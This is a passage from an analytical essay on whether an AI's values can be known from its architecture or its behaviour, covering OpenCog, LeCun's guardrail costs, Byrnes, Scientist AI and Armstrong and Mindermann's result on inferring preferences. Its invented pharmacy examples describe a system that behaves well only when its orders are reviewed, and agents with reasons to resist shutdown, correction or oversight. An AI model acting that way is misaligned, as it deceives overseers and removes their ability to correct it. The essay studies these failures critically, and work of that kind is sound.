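This means that if the system takes this action in this context, it will achieve this goal with probability *p*. Goertzel argued that OpenCog uses these relations to choose what to do, so a person can in principle look them up and see which goal an action serves.

Suppose the pharmacy's system works this way and can choose between a full order and a small one. It has GoalNodes for "patients supplied", "pharmacist approves" and "money saved", each with a weight. It scores an order by multiplying each goal's probability by its weight and adding up the results. (The scoring rule and all the numbers are invented for the example.) System A gives a weight of 3 to supplying patients, 0 to approval and 1 to saving money. System B gives 0 to supplying patients, 3 to approval and 1 to saving money. Both have learned the same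 links.

| Context and action | Patients supplied | Pharmacist approves | Money saved | Score in A | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review, full order | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Review, small order | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| No review, full order | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| No review, small order | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

When their orders are reviewed, both systems place the full order, so a pharmacist who sees only the orders cannot tell them apart. Without review, A still places the full order, but B switches to the small one. An inspector who reads the two systems' memories can predict this difference on the first day, because A's weight is on the patients and B's is on approval.

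Knowing the design helps the inspector find where to look and gives a reason to believe that the numbers stored there determine the orders. Without that reason, the entry marked "patients supplied" might be a leftover that no other part of the program uses.

Goertzel proposed applying this method in stages. While a young OpenCog was doing simple things, its developers would first check that the contents of its AtomSpace were compatible with the friendly case and not with the other three. As the system matured and did more complicated things, they would check that it was not drifting towards those three.

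This plan is sensible, but it supports a different claim from his original one. It uses the architecture to let developers check whether the teaching has worked, which they wouldn't need to do if the design alone settled the question. In 2012 there was no trained system to inspect.

His sketch also leaves open what the teaching would change. If programmers write the goals and set their weights, and lessons only revise the links, then any kindness in the system comes from the programmers and the teaching adds only skill. If lessons can add goals or change their weights, the inspector has to check the system again after each round of teaching.

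Goertzel acknowledged that the links in a very complex OpenCog might be hard to understand. A young system that distinguishes 20 contexts, 10 actions and 3 goals has at most 600 links of this type, few enough to read in an afternoon. If 30 yes-or-no features describe the context instead, there are more than a billion contexts and about 32 billion possible links. Rather than store them all, a system would store general rules and infer the rest as needed, so anyone inspecting it would have to follow the inferences as well. Goertzel also intended human-level intelligence to emerge from the interaction of OpenCog Prime's components, so understanding each component of a young system well might not help much in understanding the mature one.

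### What inspection could miss

A comment in the same thread considers how well inspection would deal with each of Armstrong's cases. The commenter was not very worried about concealment in a young, unsophisticated AI whose source code people can mostly read, because an inspector would find that its utility function, the formula for what it tries to maximise, contained nothing about being nice. The inspector would also find that the system was being nice only to keep humans cooperative while its reward counter went up. System B is a simple example of such a system. The commenter thought a careless team might find this and still explain it away, by persuading itself that acting friendly is the same as being friendly.

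The changeable and miscategorising cases seemed most fatal to the commenter, because reading the code does not expose them. An inspector who sees a program working well today learns little about what it will do in very different circumstances. System A, for example, has the right goal, and its memory contains links for a full order and a small one. With a much larger budget, it may work out that buying every box of a medicine in the region would raise the probability of supplying its own patients from 0.9 to 0.99, though this would leave every other hospital there unable to buy any. The inspector could not have found this plan in the young system's memory, because the system had never had enough money to consider it. The commenter mentioned proposals to state desirable properties abstractly and check that they hold for everything the code could do, including future changes to itself, but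 stating the properties would be very hard.

Miscategorisation is also difficult because people have no access to how their own brains represent a category. Someone who saw their own brain's firing pattern for blue would not recognise it, so they could not check whether a pattern in a machine matched it. They could test the machine on examples instead, but the examples would cover only a narrow range of situations, as in Yudkowsky's argument about Terri Schiavo.

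OpenCog's readable labels don't remove this difficulty. The inspector is reassured to see "patients supplied" with a weight of 3, but a programmer chose that label, and the label and weight would be the same if the system counted only people in beds as patients. In *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008), Yudkowsky had made a similar complaint about AI programs that store facts such as "apple is a fruit". The word "apple" reminds a human reader of many things, such as how an apple looks, feels and tastes, but storing the word doesn't put any of them in the program. The economist Robin Hanson, who had worked in AI, objected in the comments that programmers give their data structures suggestive names for convenience and know that a name contains no knowledge. Goertzel presumably knew this too, but an inspector still has to work out a node's meaning from its connections to everything else in the memory,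 which takes much longer than reading its label.

The commenter concluded that raising an AI like a child is one of a class of proposals that appear to work while the AI is young and then prove deadly once it is smarter than its makers. The commenter gave "I know my architecture!" as an example of a plausible-sounding appeal that could spare a project a lot of inconvenient work. But the commenter did not object to a machine having something like a childhood, and put the chance that a serious project would include a stage of slow teaching, comparable to a baby's, at more than 50 per cent. These arguments establish that assessing a young system's goals does not rule out bad outcomes later. The likelihood of those outcomes depends on what the system already has when teaching begins, which is also the main issue in comparing it with a child.

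### Why upbringing works on children

*Detached Lever Fallacy* takes its title from a story about a television show. A spaceship captain captures an alien ship that can pass through asteroids, pulls off the lever that controls this ability and takes it home, and his own ship can then do the same. The captain credits the lever because he can see it move but can't see the machinery it controlled. Yudkowsky thought that people who want to give an AI kind parents were making the same mistake. Parents' treatment of their children is visible and varies between families, but the part of the brain that responds to it is hidden and present in nearly every child, so people forget that it is necessary.

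He supported this with an argument from evolutionary biology. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always grows it, because it needs a way to sense the cold and a connection from the sensor to the coat. An observer who moves the animal somewhere cold and watches the fur appear may think the cold alone caused it. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to culture, suggesting that doubters try "raising a fish as a Mormon or sending a lizard to college".

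What children learn can also differ from what they are exposed to. Children who grow up hearing a mixture of makeshift languages without a proper grammar develop a creole, a full language with its own grammar. According to Yudkowsky, Soviet educators found that no amount of indoctrination could turn children into perfectly selfless workers. He thought humans probably have an inborn tendency to return kindness for kindness and hatred for hatred, which would explain why loving parents often succeed in raising kind children. A machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips has no such tendency, so a loving childhood would not change its goal.

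He concluded from this that building a machine that is nice whatever happens to it should be easier than building one that becomes nice only if its parents are kind, because the second machine needs everything the first one needs, plus a dependence on its upbringing. So a designer who does not know how to build niceness in directly also does not know how to build a machine that will acquire it from loving parents.

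A reader of the essay found an exception to the premise. A program that can multiply any two numbers is simpler than one that can multiply any two numbers except 6 and 13. General abilities produce many conditional responses with little added complexity, so a general learner that picks up niceness from its teachers might be easier to build than a machine with niceness written in. Modern neural networks partly support this objection. Yudkowsky had imagined programmers writing a machine's emotional responses line by line, but developers now train networks to answer politely without writing any rule for politeness. This weakens the claim that anyone who cannot program a trait directly has no hope of teaching it, though it doesn't show whether the resulting system values what its teachers value.

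Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether they could at least agree that a grown AI's state would depend on the environment that raised it. Yudkowsky preferred to say that it would depend on how its makers had programmed the child AI to depend on the environment. Goertzel could have accepted this, because he claimed to know how OpenCog would respond to teaching and he knew that it was not built like a human. The lever argument works against someone who expects good results from what Yudkowsky called "a little AI of unspecified internal source code". When the designer has specified the code, the argument amounts to a request to identify the machinery that will respond to kindness. Armstrong made much the same request four years later.

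A commenter in the 2012 thread argued from psychopathy that the machinery for learning other people's values is easy to lose. Disabling a few features of a human brain leaves it almost identical to everyone else's, but is enough to produce a person nobody can reliably teach to share those values. The commenter's rule was that nobody should try to raise an AI as a child if it differs from a typical human by more than a psychopath does, a test OpenCog would fail immediately.

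The commenter cited no studies, and the claim that upbringing cannot help such people is stronger than the argument needs. If it is even roughly right, though, general similarity to humans does not guarantee that a mind is teachable, because the mind could share nearly all of the human architecture and still lack the part that matters. Even so, a teachable mind might not need the human version of that part, just as a helicopter does not need an aeroplane's wings. Armstrong's critics could say that the example even favours Goertzel's approach, since it makes particular components more important than overall resemblance. Goertzel would then need to say which component of OpenCog makes it teachable.

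Another participant argued that children respond to child-rearing because of specific and very complex adaptations, which cognitive scientists have only partly mapped. A researcher who says that a program will respond like a human child must therefore believe either that this research is wrong or that the program contains all the necessary adaptations, although no one knows how they work. Goertzel had said that OpenCog would turn out loving, possibly by some other route, not that it would respond like a child. His claim therefore avoids the dilemma, but the success of human parents is then no longer evidence for it.

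One commenter estimated that teaching human values to a very alien system would take at least about ten petabytes (ten million gigabytes) of good examples. The commenter reasoned that human values are some function of a human brain, so a really good model of them would need at least as much information as the brain contains. That minimum does not follow, because a function of the brain can contain much less information than the brain does. A brain's weight, for example, takes only a few digits to write down. The commenter made a better point about what the examples should be. The serial killer Ted Bundy had human values, so a developer who copied the values of humans in general would still not have made the machine kind.

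Yudkowsky and Soares still make largely the same argument. On their book's website, the page *Can't we just train it to act like a human?* says that neither babies nor AIs are blank slates and repeats the Soviet example. It argues that an AI, "with its radically different architecture and origin", would not respond to a kindergarten or a Soviet training programme as a human would, and that current methods will produce an AI with values different from ours.

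This is also an inference from architecture to values, though a pessimistic one. The difference in architecture is a good reason to give up expectations borrowed from children, but a weaker reason to expect different values, because two different mechanisms can produce the same result. The Soviet example is similarly limited, because it concerns people whose inborn drives resisted the training, and a machine without those drives might be easier to shape, for better or worse. The page also cites evidence from behaviour, namely that ChatGPT seems to lead mentally unwell users deeper into psychosis. This is a serious failing, but training on the approval of users and raters could explain it at least as well as an alien architecture could. *Nature < Nurture for AIs* makes the opposing case that, for systems trained on human writing, what they learn matters more than what their makers build in.

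### How many minds could people raise?

Before raising the example of psychopathy, the commenter had said that upbringing might work only within a "tiny hyperbubble in mind space centered around humans". Mind space here contains every possible mind, with similar minds close together. Goertzel thanked the commenter for "sharing your personal feeling" and asked for an argument. He wanted to know whether the commenter had an estimate of the bubble's size and a specific measure on the space of minds for calculating it.

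A measure is a rule that assigns a size to every set of things, here every set of possible minds. Without one, "tiny" has no definite meaning, and the choice of measure can greatly change the answer. Suppose there are 1,000 possible designs and 10 of them would respond well to a kind upbringing. If every design counts equally, the share is 1 per cent. But if engineers would build only 20 of the designs, including all 10 of those, and each of the 20 is equally likely, the share among the machines people might raise is 50 per cent. Yudkowsky's count of possible image categories had the same weakness.

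The commenter conceded Goertzel's point, replying that mind space was tricky to pin down, "so let's just say the bubble is really tiny". But Goertzel had no measure either, and his "very likely" was also a claim about probability. If neither side can say how common teachable minds are, a designer is not entitled to assume that OpenCog is one of them.

Goertzel also asked which properties a mind needs for a good upbringing to have a reasonable chance of working, and which properties of the human mind are essential to it. This question is more useful, and people can investigate it. One participant suggested comparing human cultures, studying autistic people and others whose minds differ from the typical one, and studying psychopaths, who get past society's checks on behaviour. The same participant thought that the mistakes of early AGIs would be very revealing if nobody patched them first.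 Someone else proposed greatly raising the intelligence of an octopus, whose evolutionary history is very different from ours, to see how its friendliness changed, but the obvious practical difficulties soon came up.

### What became of OpenCog

Goertzel's prediction applied only if people taught an OpenCog system to be loving and ethical, and only to a system capable enough for those words to apply. *Safe Baby AGI* (Bieger, 2015) held that nobody could say much about an AGI's behaviour, or about its interaction with its environment, until researchers could study such a system empirically. On that view, both Goertzel and the commenter who mentioned the tiny bubble should have waited for that research.

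Researchers used OpenCog in published work on AI, but it never became the human-level system that Goertzel and his team were trying to finish in 2012. He and his collaborators have since been rebuilding it as OpenCog Hyperon, with a redesigned AtomSpace and a new programming language called MeTTa. Hyperon has not reached human level either, so his prediction remains untested. The systems that people now train on human feedback at a large scale are neural networks, which have no GoalNodes to inspect.

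The first stage of Goertzel's plan did not require human-level intelligence. A small OpenCog system that had learned a few simple tasks from a teacher would have been enough to test whether its links pointed to the teacher's goals or only to the teacher's approval. Neither he nor anyone else appears to have published such a test.

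## 2012 to 2026: designs said to build values in

Goertzel counted on teachers to give an AI its values. Other researchers have looked for an architecture that would settle the matter before any teaching began. Earlier in 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, had asked what anyone could predict about the motives of a machine far more intelligent than its makers. He argued that intelligence alone predicts very little, because more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on an island. But Bostrom saw three other grounds for prediction:

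- **Design competence.** If the designers can engineer a goal system that stably pursues the goal they chose, observers can predict that the machine will pursue that goal.
- **Inheritance.** If engineers copy a machine directly from a human template, for instance by emulating a brain in detail, it may keep that person's motives. Bostrom advised caution here, because the copying or later enhancements could easily corrupt them.
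- **Convergent instrumental reasons.** Agents with very different final goals have reasons to do some of the same things, such as staying in existence, because these help with almost any goal.

Knowing what designers want helps predict a system's values only if they can build what they want. Bostrom noted that the orthogonality thesis leaves open how hard it would be in practice to give a superintelligence a goal that respects people. He expected a simple goal like counting sand to be easier to build than anything resembling human values.

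Instrumental reasons help an observer predict a system's means more than its ends. A pharmacy system that aims to keep patients supplied and one that aims to win approval both have a reason to avoid being switched off, so predicting that a system will resist shutdown does not help to show which goal it has. Instrumental reasons also make early mistakes more serious. An agent with a slightly wrong final goal has a reason to stop anyone from correcting it, since it is more likely to achieve that goal if it still has it later.

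### Loosemore's weak constraints

Richard Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, objected to a scenario Gary Marcus had described in the *New Yorker*, in which a powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore thought people found this plausible because they assumed one type of architecture, which he called Canonical Logical AI. In this architecture, each symbol stands for a definite thing, rules combine the symbols into statements, and the machine's goals are also statements. A utility function scores every state of the world, and the machine seeks the highest score. If someone has written the goal badly, nothing else in the machine outweighs it.

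Loosemore's alternative was "swarm relaxation", in which weak constraints connect many simple elements. Many of these elements don't represent anything specific. They keep adjusting their states to satisfy as many constraints as they can. Some models of reading work this way. When a smudge covers part of a letter, the neighbouring letters and the stored patterns of known words push the network towards the right reading, without any rule about smudges. Loosemore expected the goals in such a system to take the same form, with thousands of weak constraints influencing any major plan, so that one faulty constraint could not override the rest.

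This protection depends on the faults being independent. Suppose 101 constraints vote on a plan, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that most of them are wrong is far below one in a billion. But if the system learned all 101 from the same flawed lessons, they may all go wrong together, and the chance of a wrong majority could be as high as 10 per cent. A pharmacy system that learned its constraints from one group of pharmacists would be exposed to this risk. The architecture guards against isolated errors in the goals, but it does not supply their content.

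Loosemore also argued that a machine with the logical design could never become intelligent enough to be dangerous. A superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong, yet the machine in the story carries on with the drip while its programmers tell it that the plan comes from a design error. Loosemore called the assumption behind this behavior the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A machine that ignored such evidence about the drip would presumably have ignored evidence on other occasions, which would have kept it from becoming that intelligent.

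Defenders of these scenarios had accused critics like Loosemore and Hibbard of anthropomorphism. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* (2015), a revised version of the paper, Loosemore replied that he was only holding the machine to logical consistency and had said nothing about human values. This fairly answered the accusation, but a reader found a gap in his argument. A machine built to maximise a badly written rule for benevolence can learn from its programmers' protests that they would have preferred a different rule, and still maximise the first one without contradiction. Loosemore answered that the reader was repeating the standard view and that his paper had already refuted it.

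As evidence for his alternative, Loosemore counted about seven billion people as working examples of swarm relaxation, against no human-level AI of the logical type. He acknowledged that nobody had yet built a complete AI on this principle. But people share one evolutionary origin, so they are closer to one example than to seven billion. They also have inborn drives, and their good sense about dopamine drips might come from those drives as much as from how their brains weigh constraints. When a reader asked about empathy, Loosemore called designing it in an "elementary step", assuming that the designers know what empathy is and how to build it. His case therefore depends partly on inheritance from humans and partly on Bostrom's condition that the designers are competent.

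### Sotala's reply

Kaj Sotala had written for MIRI about how hard human values are to specify, but in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015) he conceded a good deal. He imagined programmers giving an AI a series of tasks, such as stacking some blocks, turning off the lights, and writing a sonnet and defending the wording of its first line. Each task requires the AI to work out from context what the programmer means. An AI that took "make people happy" as an instruction to put people on dopamine drips would have failed these tests long before. Today's language models usually interpret ordinary requests in context, which supports this part of the argument.

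Sotala kept a weaker claim, that an AI will find human values harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts. It might pass every test and still extend its teachers' values to new situations in ways they would reject. One possible reason is that a machine would lack information people have, such as the experience of empathy. Sotala had spoken to someone who claimed to have no emotional empathy and who, until a rather late age, had thought other people cried deliberately to gain sympathy. This person was still socially successful and even charismatic. Many people may also behave well because others reward and punish them, in which case an AI with similar habits would behave worse as it gained power. Human values may also depend on human needs. A machine that never eats could come to value a cow's life as much as a person's much sooner than people would.

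Goertzel had recently proposed the opposite in his Value Learning Thesis. He claimed that a system will very likely end up with human values if people teach it those values consistently and thoroughly as it grows from below human intelligence to the human level, and if it has little computing power beyond what it needs to meet their requests. In 2012 he had based his confidence on OpenCog, but the thesis covers cognitive systems in general, so knowledge of one architecture can no longer support it. The thesis relies more on the limit on computing power, presumably because a system that can barely complete its lessons has little capacity left for deceiving its teachers.

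A commenter objected that nobody knows how to check this limit. An OpenCog designer replied that the team knew something about how each algorithm's abilities grow with computing power, because it had designed the algorithms. Developers could also copy a young system, alter the copies' brains and watch how their behaviour changed. This is more informative than the earlier plan to read goals from OpenCog's memory, because if deleting a stored goal leaves a copy's choices unchanged, developers learn that the goal's label was misleading.

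The same commenter argued that learning a value is riskier than learning other concepts. A program that mislabels one dog photograph in a thousand is good enough, because the photographs keep coming from the same source. An AI that acts on a learned value changes the world, and so creates situations unlike the ones in which it learned. Sotala thought this argument would wrongly imply that people can't extend their values to new situations either. Few people consider dopamine drips while learning right from wrong, Sotala reasoned, yet most reject the idea at once, so ordinary lessons must somehow cover it. The commenter replied that people almost certainly have inborn help that a general learning algorithm would lack.

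### LeCun's hard-wired costs

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes an architecture with six modules that LeCun proposed that year, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts how that state will change, and an actor proposes sequences of actions. A short-term memory records states and costs, and a configurator prepares the other modules for each task. The cost module is responsible for values. It outputs a single number, the machine's "discomfort", which the machine acts to minimise over the long run. One part of this module, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired, and training cannot change it. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost.

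LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, divided the costs into a task objective and "guardrail" objectives, immutable terms that are supposed to ensure safety. The machine imagines the results of its actions one step at a time:

**next state = Pred(current state, action)**

It then looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total:

**task cost of the final state + guardrail costs of all the states along the way**

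Suppose the pharmacy's system has a task cost of 1 for every thousand pounds it spends and a guardrail cost of 100 for every patient who goes without medicine. A full order costs £8,000 and leaves nobody short, for a total of 8. A small order costs £3,000 but leaves one patient short, for a total of 103. The system places the full order whether or not a pharmacist will review it, because neither cost depends on review. Here the architecture justifies expecting the same order with or without review, which behaviour alone could not justify, at least if the rest of the system works as its designers intend.

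But the guardrail applies to the *predicted* state, and the system has learned how to perceive and predict. If the missing patient is an outpatient and the system has learned to represent only people in beds, it scores the small order at 3 and chooses it, so the patient goes without even though the hard-wired rule is intact. This is Armstrong's miscategorising case again, in a machine that has no motive to conceal anything.

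LeCun's immutable terms may also be less fixed in practice. His 2022 position paper allowed the configurator to modulate the intrinsic cost so that the machine would behave differently at different times, and Meta AI listed how to build and train the configurator among the open problems. A learned module could then change how much a guardrail counts without changing the guardrail. Also, if the cost module uses the world model's internal representation of "patient", and that representation shifts as the model learns, an unchanged rule may start responding to something else.

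LeCun has also drawn a pessimistic conclusion from architecture. In a talk partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasted systems that are safe by design with language models, whose developers rely on fine-tuning. In his 2024 Harvard slides, he called language models uncontrollable and gave a formula. If each token (a word or piece of a word) has a probability *e* of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.001 and *n* is 1,000, that is about 37 per cent. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and the model can never recover from one. Models that now write out long chains of reasoning often find and correct their own mistakes, so knowing that a model produces one token at a time did not justify so strong a conclusion.

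### Byrnes's criticism

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Steven Byrnes accepted that LeCun's architecture might lead to kind and controllable machines, but objected that nobody knows what code to put in the intrinsic cost. LeCun had suggested drives resembling hunger, pain and curiosity, and each gives a machine a reason to seek power. A machine that dislikes a low battery and suspects that people might not recharge it has a reason to make sure it never needs their permission. Removing those drives would not be enough, because curiosity may be necessary for the machine to learn at all, and a useful aim like designing a better solar cell gives it similar reasons to seek power.

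LeCun had also suggested social drives, such as finding human praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. Since his paper gave only a few phrases to these, Byrnes had to guess how they might work:

1. Engineers record video from the robot's point of view. People rate the frames from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy, whether anyone is praising the robot and whether a human is in pain.
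2. A weighted average turns the ratings into one score, with pain counting against it, and engineers train a network to predict the score.
3. They freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

This design is very close to Hibbard's plan of 2001, and Byrnes found similar faults in it. A robot that strapped people to beds and gave them heroin could get excellent scores if the people kept thanking it. The frozen network has to score scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic has to score plans unlike any the robot has tried. The robot's search for good scores makes both problems worse, because it tends to find cases that the networks score wrongly. In one of Byrnes's examples, a robot enjoys films of happy people, starts editing its own films, and finds that a strange visual texture pleases it more than any real person could.

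Byrnes anticipated the defense that LeCun had published a vision of the whole machine and left every part sketchy. He compared the proposal to a plan for engineering a new intelligent species that gave only a few sentences to whether the species would care about people. He thought work on everything else in such a plan should stop until someone had solved that problem.

LeCun left Meta in November 2025. He started a company, AMI Labs, to develop world models (Becher, 2026, *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*). *Yann LeCun Raises $1 Billion to Build AI That Understands the Physical World* quotes a press release in which the company promises systems that are "controllable and safe". In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun said that producing an action without being able to predict its consequences might be dangerous. Guardrail costs need good predictions, but good predictions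 would also help a machine with bad values, so progress on world models is not by itself progress on the intrinsic cost.

### Brains that learn and brains that steer

Byrnes's criticism comes from a theory of the human brain, which he set out in a 2022 series of essays, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. He divides the brain into two systems. The larger one, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge of the world and learns during a person's lifetime. The smaller one, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate circuits that evolution has shaped. These circuits supply rewards and punishments that steer which desires the larger system learns. The intrinsic cost in LeCun's architecture has roughly the same function as these circuits.

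If the theory is right, knowledge of the architecture gives a definite answer to Armstrong's question about upbringing. A machine with the learning system and a few simple rewards would learn from a loving family how to get those rewards. Kind treatment would not make it kind unless its builders had also given it something like the human social circuits. Like the commenter who raised psychopathy in 2012, Byrnes points to people who feel hunger, pain and curiosity like everyone else but do not become kind when others treat them kindly. Yudkowsky had claimed in his lever argument that some hidden machinery must respond to parental love, and Byrnes says where in the brain to look for it.

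Bostrom wrote that the brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill would look almost identical under a microscope, and that differences that appear small can have profound effects. According to Byrnes, this makes inheritance a poor guide for engineers who imitate only part of the brain.

Nobody has worked out how the human social circuits operate. Much of the difficulty is that a gene cannot refer directly to a concept that the cortex has not yet learned. A newborn has no concept of "my friend is disappointed", and when the concept does form, the innate circuits have no label identifying the pattern of brain activity that represents it. Yet most people come to find a friend's disappointment unpleasant. In 2024 Byrnes published a sketch of how this might happen, in which innate circuits respond to brief moments when a person's brain simulates what someone else feels.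 The sketch is a neuroscience hypothesis and is far from being code that an engineer could install.

Byrnes's forecast depends on a disputed theory of the brain, and it applies to machines that acquire their motives mainly from reward. Language models first learn by imitating human text, which is full of people caring about one another. His argument does not show that such training cannot produce a system that cares about people, though a system could learn to write like a caring person without caring about anyone.

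### An AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of choosing good goals altogether. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict the world without wanting anything from it. It has two main components. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. Both are supposed to keep track of uncertainty, so that an answer reflects every plausible theory in proportion to its probability:

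**P(answer | data) = sum over theories of P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data)**

One intended use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail on other AI systems. Suppose the pharmacy's system tries to buy every box of a medicine in the region, and Scientist AI estimates the probability of serious harm. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to the theory that other hospitals have their own reserves, which would make the risk 0.01, and 0.2 to the theory that they have none, which would make it 0.5. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.108. If the hospital has set the limit at 0.05, the guardrail blocks the order, which would have gone through if the estimate had relied only on the more probable theory.

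The safety claim rests on the objective. A perfect predictor of this type chooses the answer that the evidence supports, regardless of what effects the answer would have. The pharmacy could then rely on it for the same reason it relies on a thermometer. But any real Scientist AI would use trained neural networks to approximate the ideal calculation. Engineers would still have to find out whether the resulting network computes honest probabilities or has acquired aims during training. They would also have to teach it what "serious harm" means, with the difficulties about categories that this involves.

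Even a perfect predictor can affect what it predicts. If it forecasts a run on a bank and the bank's customers hear the forecast, they may cause the run. Its makers could ask what would happen if nobody saw its answer, but that answer may be wrong once people see it.

Users could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would most probably achieve a goal, carrying out that action and reporting the result. The combined system would pursue the user's goal even though the predictor had none. The absence of goals is therefore at most a property of the predictor, and the hospital would need to examine everything connected to it. Companies have strong commercial reasons to build agents this way, because customers pay for work as well as answers. Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI partly as a check on agents, and in June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a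 non-profit, to develop the design.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun for work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should give AI systems "maternal instincts". He reasoned that the only known example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He wanted any machines that surpass people to care about people as mothers care about their children. He also said he did not know how to do this technically.

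Hinton named a human trait and left the mechanism to others. His suggestion still has some value, because it identifies a kind of relationship to aim for and implies that obedience will not last. But his example supports the proposal only if a machine can have whatever makes mothers behave as they do. Biologists have found part of this mechanism in animals. In 2014 Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard reported that stimulating one group of cells in the hypothalamus made male mice groom pups that they would normally have attacked. An engineer copying this would need a machine with such a drive, a way for it to recognise whom the drive is for, and some reason to think that both would survive further training. A warm manner towards users would not be enough, since a language model can learn that from text or from its raters' approval.

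The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, speaking at the same conference, rejected Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection applies even if engineers find the mechanism, because a good mother often overrules her child. A pharmacy system built to act like a mother might withhold a painkiller that an adult patient had the right to choose.

LeCun replied that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of objective-driven AI, and named submission to humans and empathy as two guardrails that he would hard-wire. This at least gives the instinct a place in the architecture. But someone still has to write the term for empathy, and Byrnes had asked LeCun two years earlier what code it would contain.

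## 2018 onwards: why behaviour alone does not reveal values

Even if nobody can write down a term for empathy, a machine might still learn what people value by watching what they do. This method, called inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. The hospital faces the same inverse problem when it tries to infer the pharmacy system's values from its orders.

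Stuart Armstrong, who in 2012 had asked for a way to tell his four cases apart, later worked on this problem with Sören Mindermann in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They showed that an observer can know everything an agent would ever do and still not know what it values. They wrote about machines that study people, but the mathematics applies equally to people who study machines.

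### Policies, rewards and planners

The proof uses three definitions:

- A **policy** is a complete rule for behaviour. It specifies what the agent does in every possible situation.
- A **reward function** gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, which represents how much the agent values it.
- A **planner** turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all of the agent's rationality, along with its biases and mistakes.

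A planner *p* and a reward function *R* together produce the policy π:

**p(R) = π**

The observer sees only π and has to work out both *p* and *R*. This is like trying to identify two numbers from their product. If the product is 12, the numbers could be 3 and 4, 2 and 6, or −3 and −4.

Suppose that stocks of a medicine are low, and the pharmacy system can place a full order or a small one. It always places the full order. At least three pairs produce this policy:

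| Planner | Reward for full order | Reward for small order | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | −1 | Full order |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 1 | Full order |
| Fixed rule: places a full order whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Full order |

The rational system values full orders, so it places one. The anti-rational system values small orders but always does what it values least, so it also places a full order. The fixed-rule system values nothing.

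The general proof also uses the fixed rule. For any policy and any reward function, one can define a planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy. That planner and reward function together fit the behaviour, so no behaviour can rule out any reward function. This is a stronger result than the problem of telling a friendly system from one concealing its values, which observing them unsupervised at night could solve.

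Earlier researchers had described two milder ambiguities. The first is harmless, because doubling every reward does not change the agent's choices. The second arises when two reward functions favour the same actions in one environment but different actions in another. An observer can tell these functions apart by watching an agent that always acts optimally in enough environments. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped the assumption that the agent acts optimally, and without it the ambiguity remains however many environments the observer sees.

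A hospital that already knew the whole policy could predict tonight's order without choosing between the pairs. The choice matters when somebody acts on the inferred values. If the developer built a successor with a rational planner and the reward function inferred from the old system, the first pair's reward function would give the successor a reason to place full orders, the second's would give it a reason to place small ones, and the third's would give it no reason to do either.

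The losses from a wrong inference can be large. With two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, the worst mistake loses 2 points. A machine with no information about the reward function can flip a coin and expect to lose at most 1 point, but no strategy can guarantee a smaller expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, in general, some reward function makes the machine's loss at least half of the worst possible one, whatever the machine does.

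### Preferring the simplest pair

The anti-rational system looks absurd, and the obvious reply is to choose the simplest pair that fits. The paper measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing in question. The argument that this does not help runs as follows:

1. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains a recipe for the policy, which is to run the planner on the reward function. So no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
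2. The fixed-rule pair consists of the policy and a short instruction to ignore rewards. It is therefore close to the minimum.
3. Another pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever the agent in fact does and 0 to everything else, and its planner takes the highest immediate reward. This agent values doing exactly what it does. The pair is also close to the minimum.
4. Anyone can turn a pair into its opposite by putting a minus sign on the planner and another on the reward function. The two signs cancel, so the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer.

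These steps depend on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the right pair is written as a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, one that can briefly express operations like adding a minus sign.

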